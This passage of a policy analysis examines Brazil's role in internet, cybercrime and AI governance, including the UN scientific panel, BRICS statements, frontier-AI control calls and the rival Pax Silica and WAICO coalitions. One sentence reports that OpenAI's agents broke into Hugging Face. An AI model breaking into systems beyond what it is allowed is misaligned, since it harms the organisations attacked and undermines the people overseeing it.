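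Even this modest text nearly failed. CircleID reports that governments challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in one late draft, and the United States indicated that it might call for a vote. American technology organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the forum, and the United States eventually let the text pass with a long list of reservations. The text refers to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach 51 times, but governments kept everyone else out of the room for the final negotiations.

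The General Assembly also took note of guidelines for running multistakeholder meetings that a second NETmundial produced in São Paulo in April 2024. The guidelines deal with procedural problems like those participants complained about in 2014. Brazil has had more success shaping how such meetings work than giving them power.

### Joining the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Countries that join agree to criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer system, to give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and to help with one another's investigations. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the convention can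 join only by invitation.

Brazil was sceptical of the Budapest Convention for years. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, Brazil argued that the treaty was Western-biased and not inclusive, since Brazil had no part in the original drafting. At meetings of BRICS, then a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, it supported Russia's call for a new treaty to replace Budapest. But Brazil abstained when the UN voted in 2019 on starting work on one.

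In December 2019 the Brazilian government announced that it had begun to join the Budapest Convention. The Senate approved this in December 2021, and Brazil acceded on 30 November 2022 as the 68th party, according to the Council of Europe's *Brazil accedes to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022).

Brazil joined the convention mainly to get evidence from abroad faster. Suppose police in Recife are investigating a gang that empties bank accounts, and the gang's messages are on an American company's servers. The company may delete them within weeks, while a formal request for evidence can take many months. Under the convention, Brazil can ask the United States to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares the formal request. Each member also has a contact point that other members' police can reach at any hour. *Brazil joins Budapest convention against cybercrime* (Platonow,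 2022) reported that the Brazilian government emphasised faster access to evidence abroad both when it started the process of joining and when it completed it. This may have been slightly optimistic, since preserving data is faster than obtaining it. Brazil also already had a legal assistance treaty with the United States.

Brazil's officials also gained access to training. In The Rio Times' *Deputies and Experts Advocate Brazil's Accession to Cybercrime Convention*, one expert argued that Brazil would accept the existing rules and also join a community that would discuss how to fight cybercrime in future. Joining required relatively little of Brazil because its law already punished hacking.

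Politics also influenced Brazil's decision to join. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, wanted closer relations with Washington and cared less than Lula about leading developing countries. CyberBRICS's *Brazil joins the Convention on Cybercrime* warned that accession could complicate Brazil's position in BRICS and at the UN. But Lula kept the policy. The convention took effect for Brazil in March 2023, two months after he returned to office, and his government incorporated it into Brazilian law that April. A president who objected strongly to accepting other countries' rules could have declined to take that last step, so the practical benefits had evidently persuaded more than one political camp.

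### The convention signed in Hanoi

The UN treaty took much longer. Governments negotiated it from 2021, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The head of Brazil's Federal Police signed for Brazil while Lula was touring Southeast Asia.

Brazil signed the convention but still had to ratify it to become a party and accept its obligations. MercoPress' *Brazil adheres to United Nations Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) describes the signature as a political act. The convention enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. States can sign it until 31 December 2026.

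Brazil had now signed a text that every UN member could help negotiate, which answered its old objection to the Budapest Convention. But the new convention borrowed heavily from Budapest, including its orders to preserve data and its contact points. The Council of Europe calls the two complementary. Russia had wanted the new convention to replace Budapest, and human rights groups had feared that it would help repressive governments collect evidence against their critics.

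The United States did not sign the UN convention in Hanoi, so Budapest remained the more useful treaty for the police in Recife, whose evidence was in California. The UN convention could help more with countries that are unlikely ever to join Budapest, such as Russia and China. Brazil has good reason to want both treaties, and joining one does not prevent it from joining the other. It is hard to credit Brazil's long refusal to join Budapest with producing the UN treaty, since Russia led the campaign for it and Brazil abstained in the vote that started the work.

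### When an outsider changes the rules

The different outcomes had a lot to do with how much the existing members needed the outsiders. The internet's address directory is valuable because almost everyone uses the same one. If a group of large countries had set up their own directory, an address might have led to different websites in São Paulo and New York, and American companies would have suffered too. Washington therefore had some reason to keep other governments satisfied. The Budapest Convention worked among its members whether or not Brazil joined. The members would have liked Brazil's help with investigations, but Brazilian police needed evidence from American companies more than American police needed evidence from Brazil.

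Brazil also had allies inside the internet address system. The engineers' organisations and ICANN itself wanted the American role to end, so Rousseff could work with them. The members of the Budapest Convention had no similar wish to rewrite it, and each new member gave them less reason to. Gruber's theory describes states that join rules which leave them worse off. Brazil faced a milder choice, because the convention did not take away the legal assistance it already had, but Brazil gained no better terms by waiting.

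The size of the demand also mattered, because an outsider can more easily persuade a great power to drop a symbolic privilege than to give up control it might later want to use. The United States gave up a right of approval that it had never used to block anything, but demands for intergovernmental oversight and immunity from American law made no progress.

On this evidence, Brazil would struggle to change American chip rules, because Washington values the control they give it and can enforce them without Brazil's cooperation. Brazil may also find fewer allies among AI companies than it found among internet engineers. The Brasil 247 column reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set global AI rules, while Lula defended the UN's universality.

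The US-China channel for AI incidents is more like the Budapest Convention. If the two governments opened it to others, Brazil could benefit from the warnings even though it had not written the definitions, and refusing on principle to join would mostly hurt Brazil itself. It would do better to join early and press for changes from inside. Brazil most wanted faster access to electronic evidence, but Budapest's members negotiated the protocol on this from 2017 to 2021, before Brazil became a full member.

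## The United Nations, BRICS and the AI summits

Brazil's government wants AI rules to come from a body in which every state has a seat from the start, so that Brazil does not have to choose between joining a club late and staying out. In practice, that body is the United Nations. In New Delhi in February 2026, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira called the UN the most legitimate and representative forum for such decisions but admitted that the multilateral system was in deep crisis, Brasil 247 reported.

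When Lula opened the General Assembly's debate in September, he also said the UN's credibility had never been so low and blamed the Security Council veto, according to the text in Exame's *Lula na ONU* (2026). In the same speech, he accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its new scientific panel on AI. He called failure to take up the regulation of AI and big technology companies an "unforgivable historical omission", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

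Lula wants to give a very hard job to the UN, even though he thinks it is failing. The choice makes some sense because the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has done most of the UN's work on AI. But on a subject like this the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

### Brazil in the chair

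The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. A different country chairs it each year and sets much of the agenda. Brazil was chair in 2024. Dias (2026) writes in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that Lula's government made digital inclusion and AI governance central to the agenda and argued that developing countries needed a meaningful say.

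South Africa took over the G20 chair, and the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg in November 2025 tied AI closely to development. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* credits Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia with central roles in shaping the digital agenda. The United States did not attend the summit and declined to join the declaration, which is not binding.

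The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. In his September speech, Lula complained that climate change had disappeared from the group's debates that year. AI will stay on the agenda because Washington has made it a focus of the Miami summit, but the chair can easily drop the language about development. A G20 presidency gives a middle power about a year of real influence over the agenda, and the next chair can undo much of what it achieved.

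Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, by which time the group had admitted Indonesia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and others. Its leaders issued a separate statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July. The statement calls for global governance "with the United Nations at its core" and for countries to avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs" (BRICS). Lula told the summit that AI must not be a privilege for the few (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

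The BRICS statement covers all three Brazilian complaints about AI rules. The members ask for developing countries to have a meaningful role in UN decisions, and support easier access to AI technology and its "critical components", which would include chips. They also affirm every country's right to regulate AI in its own territory, and oppose using standards as "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies".

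The statement also calls for avoiding regulatory fragmentation, but does not explain how that would be possible if 193 countries each wrote their own rules. It offers very little that an official could apply as an alternative to American or Chinese security standards. It favours designing systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse, and it urges prudence about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It warns mainly that such AI might end up "in the hands of a few actors". It does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities before release or reporting incidents to other governments.

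China's signature was useful to Brazil because it put one of the two leading AI powers on record in favour of UN rules. But China conceded little by signing, since its diplomats had supported such rules for years. India signed as well, and BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed the statement that September (BRICS (2025)). Five months later India hosted an AI summit, and the summit's final declaration left out the UN.

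### A panel that advises

The UN's own plans began with an advisory body on AI, which reported in September 2024. It found that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats this count. Brazil was not one of the 118. The seven initiatives included the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the safety of frontier AI, which Brazil and India endorsed, according to the UK government. When Brazil speaks up for excluded countries, it is mostly speaking for states more excluded than itself.

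The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on the details, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general publishes an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints to the panel for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China cannot fill the panel with their own specialists. Each year the panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarising existing research.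 It can also publish shorter briefs, but it cannot set standards, inspect companies or demand data from them.

More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to AP (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 of them. On 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and complained that the selection lacked transparency. The United States had let the resolution through six months earlier without asking for a vote.

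Lovelace's first objection was weak because the panel has no power to dictate anything. The worry about who sits on it is more serious, and other governments shared it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine abstained because of a Russian member's links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions. Britain voted in favour but wanted the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

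The panel's first report, published in July, gave figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power that matched Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. They may well have come from those estimates, since the panel mostly summarises existing research. The panel also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, add that the report attributed the gap between countries to their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to access. Brazil's diplomats had been making much the same argument.

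The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their refusal probably protects the panel, but it leaves the choice of policies entirely to governments.

### A dialogue that discusses

Governments discussed the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states along with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

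The Dialogue cannot adopt rules either. Its two co-chairs, in 2026 the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, choose the topics and write a summary. Like the panel, it must exclude military AI, so it cannot take up the understanding about human involvement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most of the other participating groups ranked safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will write AI security standards, because most of its members seem to want something else from it more. Brazil has an interest in both. It is short of chips and has good reason to ask for computing power, but if most of the time in Geneva goes on training and infrastructure, the rules on testing and releasing AI will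 come from elsewhere.

For the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. This is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation. The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that session whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, so supporters have one more meeting to show that they are worthwhile.

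Both bodies will have little money for this work. The resolution requires the UN to support them from existing resources and calls on donors to pay for travel from developing countries.

By November the broad support for the panel had begun to weaken. Russia proposed a resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, to support the panel and the Dialogue and affirm the UN's central role. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). That report gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

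The European Union, whose members had supported the panel in February, this time objected, as did the United States. The Russian delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, attributed the opposition to the text's language on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). But Chumakov was not neutral, and the list of sponsors may have put off as many governments as the wording did. The vote served Brazil poorly, because it won only a recommendation that Washington will ignore and opposed European governments whose help it would need to get anything stronger.

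### New Delhi

Lula went to India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 hoping to build an alternative to the dominance of American technology companies. India looked like the obvious partner because it is large, faces many of the same problems as Brazil, and had signed the BRICS statement the year before. The two governments reached agreements on critical minerals and on digital public services and AI, and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years.

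The summit's declaration disappointed the Brazilians. Dias notes that it calls for international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement" but mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. Lula was reportedly reluctant to sign it, but he did.

Brazil was uncomfortable with the word "multistakeholder" even though it had spent two decades promoting that approach for the internet and had hosted NETmundial in São Paulo, where campaigners queued at their own microphone. The practice was different in New Delhi, where Apar Gupta, an Indian writer whom Dias cites, saw company heads and national leaders meeting behind closed doors while civil society groups waited outside. If "stakeholders" means mainly the companies that sell AI, a country like Brazil has less influence than it would with a vote at the UN.

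Rafael Zanatta, who directs the Brazilian digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, thinks India's economic plans explain the split. In the year before the summit, Narendra Modi's government had pushed hard for minerals, chips, data centres and workforce training. Zanatta considers this approach closely aligned with what the United States wants. India also wants to rely less on China for minerals. It signed Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, while Brazil had not taken part in the discussions.

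India can thus get much of what it wants by bargaining with Washington directly, and praising the UN in the declaration would have done little for the investment deals that companies had come to announce. It has not abandoned the principle. The Tribune says India has consistently argued that governance should not freeze the gap in capability between countries, which is very close to Araújo Castro's old complaint, and in November it voted with Brazil for the Russian draft. But India gave up almost nothing with that vote, and it appears to support UN rules in such cases but side with the United States when it has something to gain.

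Brazil also seeks investment from large technology companies and buys their products. After his speech about domination by a few companies, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and told him about Brazil's plans to attract data centres. Dias cites a study that found Brazil's public sector had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

### The September call

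On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement comes closer than any other to a middle-power proposal on AI security. Its 22 signatories lead or represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

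The first of the statement's three demands is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It isn't clear who would make the tests mandatory, because the text addresses companies rather than legislators, and only a government can compel a company's competitors to test their models.

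The second demand is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. This arrangement would be open to countries that build no frontier models, unlike the channel between Washington and Beijing. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. With that access, a Brazilian regulator would not have to rely on an American laboratory's own claim that a model was safe.

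Finally, the signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Press reports compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors, but "enable verification" could mean only publishing methods for others to use. The statement creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. It also does not ask anyone to slow AI development, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026).

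The proposal has one clear advantage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it has no cut-off date. A threshold would apply equally to models from San Francisco, Hangzhou and São Paulo, though governments could change that when they negotiate the details.

Neither Brazil nor any other Latin American country was on the list of 21 September. The Brazilian government does not seem to have explained its absence. Loyalty to BRICS is an unlikely reason, because South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed. Brazil endorsed the Bletchley declaration, so it does not object to safety declarations in principle. It is also willing to sign texts it did not write. On 16 November, at the climate conference in Antalya, it joined a Turkish-led pledge on AI's energy and water use and its effects on jobs, which two UN agencies helped launch (Folha de Pernambuco's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global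 por IA sustentável e empregos*).

Different priorities most likely explain Brazil's absence from the September call, though this is a guess. The call is about losing control of powerful models. It mentions unequal access briefly and does not mention the market power of technology companies, which Lula attacked in New York the next day. He was also campaigning for election. Brazil's absence did not stand out, because Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were missing as well.

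Still, the decision is hard to reconcile with Brazil's complaints. The statement proposes shared incident reports and a UN institution, both of which would give Brazil more of a say than it has now. The statement remains open for signature, but by waiting, Brazil leaves it to Canada, Kenya and Singapore to work out what "capability thresholds" should mean.

### A deadline and a call without one

Guterres welcomed the September call and repeated its wording about a new institution. He also asked the General Assembly for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked governments to agree on the framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

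His own term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. In May, Brazil and Mexico agreed to work together on AI at the UN and the G20, and reaffirmed their support for Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to succeed him as secretary-general (Brasil 247's *Brasil e México defendem IA para países em desenvolvimento*).

France published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would alert one another to serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not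 sign.

Few governments back the Paris Call, but some of its signatories build frontier models, while none of the September call's do. If OpenAI kept its promise to share alerts, those alerts might help a hospital in Recife more than a UN resolution would. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders should test its models. About 400 scientists argued in October that such voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to oversee rules for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of major incidents that would eventually become public, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

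### Slow forums and what comes out of them

Governments took 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the two days of discussion in Geneva. If the scientific panel is right, the size of the software tasks that AI agents could handle doubled three to five times in that period. The US government, by comparison, cut off access to Fable 5 and restored it in 18 days.

The larger problem is that the UN can't compel either leading power to act. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in September's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump used his speech to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, Xinhua reported. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.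 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

CSIS concluded in 2025 that Washington's refusal greatly reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which specialists doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open-weight models. If the specialists are right, progress in Brazil's preferred forum may depend on the success of the private talks it distrusts.

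Defenders of the UN can argue that it is useful even if it does not bind the great powers. It gives smaller states evidence that does not come from an American company or a Chinese ministry, and can sometimes do so quickly. The panel's annual report is slow, but in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on how they had done it. Brazilian officials assessing whether the risk was real could read an account by scientists from every region of the world.

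A wide forum may also produce words and categories that negotiators or legislators use later, when governments are readier to act. The best example, the International AI Safety Report, comes from outside the UN. This scientific review, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and which Bengio also led, sorted risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. Participants in the July discussion said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and that California's law on reporting AI incidents draws on the same report. The report has no legal force, but it has apparently influenced law in both of the countries that matter most. However, only about 28 countries, including Brazil, met at Bletchley, so the example supports the case for shared evidence better than the case for universal membership.

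Borrowing within the UN is easy to trace but less impressive. The advisory body's two proposals went into the Compact and then into resolution 79/325, and the Russian draft of November centred on the bodies that the resolution had created. The G20's Johannesburg declaration took up UNESCO's ethical framework for AI, earlier UN resolutions, and principles from the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Guterres took his phrases about a new institution from the September call, so here the UN borrowed from a coalition.

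No published text from the US-China talks clearly reuses UN language. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control. The September call uses almost the same words, but dozens of earlier documents do too, so nobody could show where he got them. There is therefore still little evidence that UN texts will guide the great powers.

The 2027 consultations will be the first real test of it. If UN members agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident before Washington and Beijing published theirs, companies and regulators elsewhere could build their reporting systems around it, even if the two powers ignored it. Brazil could propose the wording without having a frontier model, but it would need to send people who understand the subject, and to win European votes as well as Russian and Chinese ones.

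## Two rival coalitions: Pax Silica and WAICO

The next UN consultations on AI are due in 2027, and both great powers have meanwhile formed their own coalitions. The United States leads Pax Silica, which deals with the AI supply chain. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Brazil signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026 but has stayed out of Pax Silica.

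### What members sign up to

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* describes it as the first time countries have organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. Countries that Washington trusts are supposed to supply one another and depend less on China.

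Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026, around the time of a summit in Washington. The European Union also joined that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The number of new members is uncertain. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten.

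China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in 2025 (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). The Chinese news site Qianlong lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. By November the Chinese government counted 38 signatories. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), although the agreement says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

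| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | A non-binding declaration | A treaty that states sign and then ratify |
| Purpose | Secure supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy | Cooperation on civilian AI, its governance and the gap between countries |
| Members | About two dozen in August 2026 | 38 signatories in November 2026 |
| Commitments | Joint projects and export controls, as political aims | Cooperation on strategies, research and training |
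| Voting | No announced rule | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails |
| Headquarters | None announced | Shanghai |
| Money | Shared investment projects | No clear public account of its funding |
| Standards | No standards body | "Common approaches", with no known power to impose them |

According to an article in E-International Relations, the two bodies do not formally conflict, since Washington wants secure supplies while Beijing promotes governance norms and open-source development. A country could in principle sell lithium through Pax Silica and discuss safety rules in WAICO.

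In June, 35 countries signed a companion text to Pax Silica, the "AI Opportunity Statement", which MLex summarises as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict rules on AI. Lula, who wants AI regulated, would find it hard to sign. Pax Silica has no standards body, but its leading member has already used it to gather support for a position on how governments should regulate AI.

The American coalition can also affect how quickly goods move through ports. The State Department plans to commit up to $50 million to a pilot scheme with Panama's ports and customs authorities. As E-International Relations describes it, software would verify cargo and assess its risk, and trusted shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals would go through a "Fast Lane". Washington wants to extend the scheme to other partners if it works. Even without any change to treaties, exporters outside the scheme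 might then wait longer than their competitors at ports they already use.

### Brazil's status in WAICO

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July (Exame, *Brasil e outros 28 países assinam acordo para criação de órgão global*, 2026). Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, was among the founding countries' representatives at the ceremony, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Brazil's foreign ministry then issued a note about the organisation. Farinelli's *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the new body supports AI that is beneficial, safe, ethical, reliable and centred on people.

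In September, however, Estado de Minas' *Brasil e China* treated Brazil's membership as a proposal. It reported that Celso Amorim had delivered a letter from Lula to Xi Jinping in Beijing, and that the initiative "suggests" that Brazil join WAICO.

The newspaper may have overlooked the signature. But both accounts can be true, because signing does not complete membership of an organisation whose treaty needs ratification. Brazil's Congress normally has to approve such a treaty before ratification, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Budapest Convention. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so, according to Yicai. Brazil therefore cannot have ratified it by September, and does not appear to have done so since.

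Brazil is a founding signatory but has not yet ratified the treaty. China already calls all 38 signatories founding members, which is somewhat premature for countries that have not ratified. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, Brazil must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but this is a light duty and Brazil can still choose not to join.

It is unclear whether the treaty has taken effect. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says it did on 26 November, but Russia's decree accepting the treaty came into force the same day, and the site may have confused the two.

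### A letter telling countries to choose

On 17 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft, in the version of the report that TechCentral published, urged them to "choose deliberately". It called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways".

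The letter did not name China or WAICO, so its wording could apply to much more than those two. An American official could also call BRICS's work on AI duplicative. India belongs to Pax Silica and also endorsed the BRICS statement calling for AI governance centered on the UN.

Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of in both coalitions. In June, Washington welcomed the country, which has large reserves of critical minerals, as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host the organization's first meeting in Astana. According to the Kazakh site Zakon.kz, the government's stated reasons for joining WAICO were to exchange good practice, build its AI capabilities and narrow the technological gap. These aims don't obviously conflict with selling minerals to American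 companies.

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters, in a report also carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not determine when Washington planned to send it or whether the text would change first. The department refused to discuss what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Kazakhstan has not visibly given up either membership. China's count of 38 in November was one more than the total from the July signings, which suggests that the report did not prompt many countries to leave.

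Even a leaked draft may lead governments considering WAICO to wait, because they now know that officials in Washington might hold membership against them. But the threat is only as strong as the benefits Washington could withdraw, and these are vague. Pax Silica members can take part in shared investment projects, yet membership does not guarantee them chips. Singapore, which took part in the launch in December, was on the same American licence list as Brazil in November.

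The letter is also hard to reconcile with Washington's own diplomacy. In September, about five weeks after the leak, the United States and China published their plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel. American officials could reply that talking to a rival about accidents is different from joining an organisation it leads. That is fair, but Kazakhstan could defend exchanging good practice in a similar way.

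### Trusted partners at Évian

The question of who counts as a trusted partner had come up in June at the G7 summit in Évian, France, which Lula attended as a guest. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set global rules, according to the Brasil 247 column. Company leaders also proposed a forum for testing models, and participants discussed giving trusted partners selective access to advanced AI. Lula replied that no forum could replace the UN.

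There is a good case for selective access, because a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do. If a developer gives it to a few hundred banks, hospitals and electricity companies first, those organizations can repair their systems before criminals have anything as good.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide who is on the list. Brazilian banks use much of the same software as American ones, so leaving them out would not make their customers less attractive to thieves. It might make them more attractive, because attackers could use a fix issued in New York to find the same flaw in São Paulo. The suspension of Anthropic's models, which began a few days before the summit, gave an idea of how such lists work, because Washington let American organisations have Mythos 5 back while foreign partners waited.

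A testing forum raises a similar problem. If only its members saw the full results, a Brazilian regulator would have to take their word that a model was safe. Brazil would gain a lot without joining if the forum published its methods and let outsiders repeat the tests.

Lula's answer was right about legitimacy, but it did not settle how Brazilian organisations would get early access to AI models. The UN cannot give a Brazilian hospital access to a model that belongs to an American company. Brazil could instead have asked for published criteria for access, such as how well an organisation protects its computers. A hospital in Recife might meet these regardless of Brazil's foreign policy. Washington might refuse, since choosing countries by friendship makes it easier to reward friendly governments, but it would then have to explain why a well-protected hospital was a security risk.

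### Why Brazil chose Shanghai

Brazil's choice can be read as *hedging*, or keeping relations with both sides so that neither can cut it off. According to Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026), the government argues that the country cannot depend on any one model, Chinese or Western, and says it talks to every initiative that might give Brazil digital sovereignty. Ettore Arpini, founder of an organisation that trains people to work in AI, told the agency that Brazil's ability to move between Chinese and Western initiatives could make it a key player.

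Kazakhstan is a better example of hedging than Brazil because it signed up to both coalitions. Brazil's links with the American side are mostly commercial. It buys software from Google, seeks investment in data centres and wants Nvidia's chips. It is not clear whether Washington ever invited Brazil into Pax Silica, so Brazil may not have chosen to stay out.

The case that Brazil is aligning itself with China rests mainly on Lula's letter to Xi, which proposed working together on open-source AI and critical minerals. Estado de Minas describes a plan that would combine Brazilian reserves with China's refineries. Amorim and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also condemned outside interference in the two countries' relations. Brazil's presence in Shanghai added to the impression of alignment, because the other Latin American states among the 29 were Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, which Washington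 has long treated as adversaries.

Brazil has also pursued minerals agreements with India, and public accounts of WAICO mention no requirement that members avoid American technology. E-International Relations places the choice in a long Latin American tradition of *autonomism*, in which governments diversify their partners to depend less on the United States. China is simply the largest alternative. On this view, a Brazilian government could lean towards Beijing on AI without wanting to belong to a Chinese bloc, just as Brazil bought reactors from West Germany in 1975 without joining NATO.

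Brazil may also have taken the seat because it required little commitment. It sent Dweck, whose department runs the civil service and government technology, while Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. It has not ratified, and it has announced no financial contribution. It can still call itself a founder and attend from the beginning, which it could not do with the Budapest Convention.

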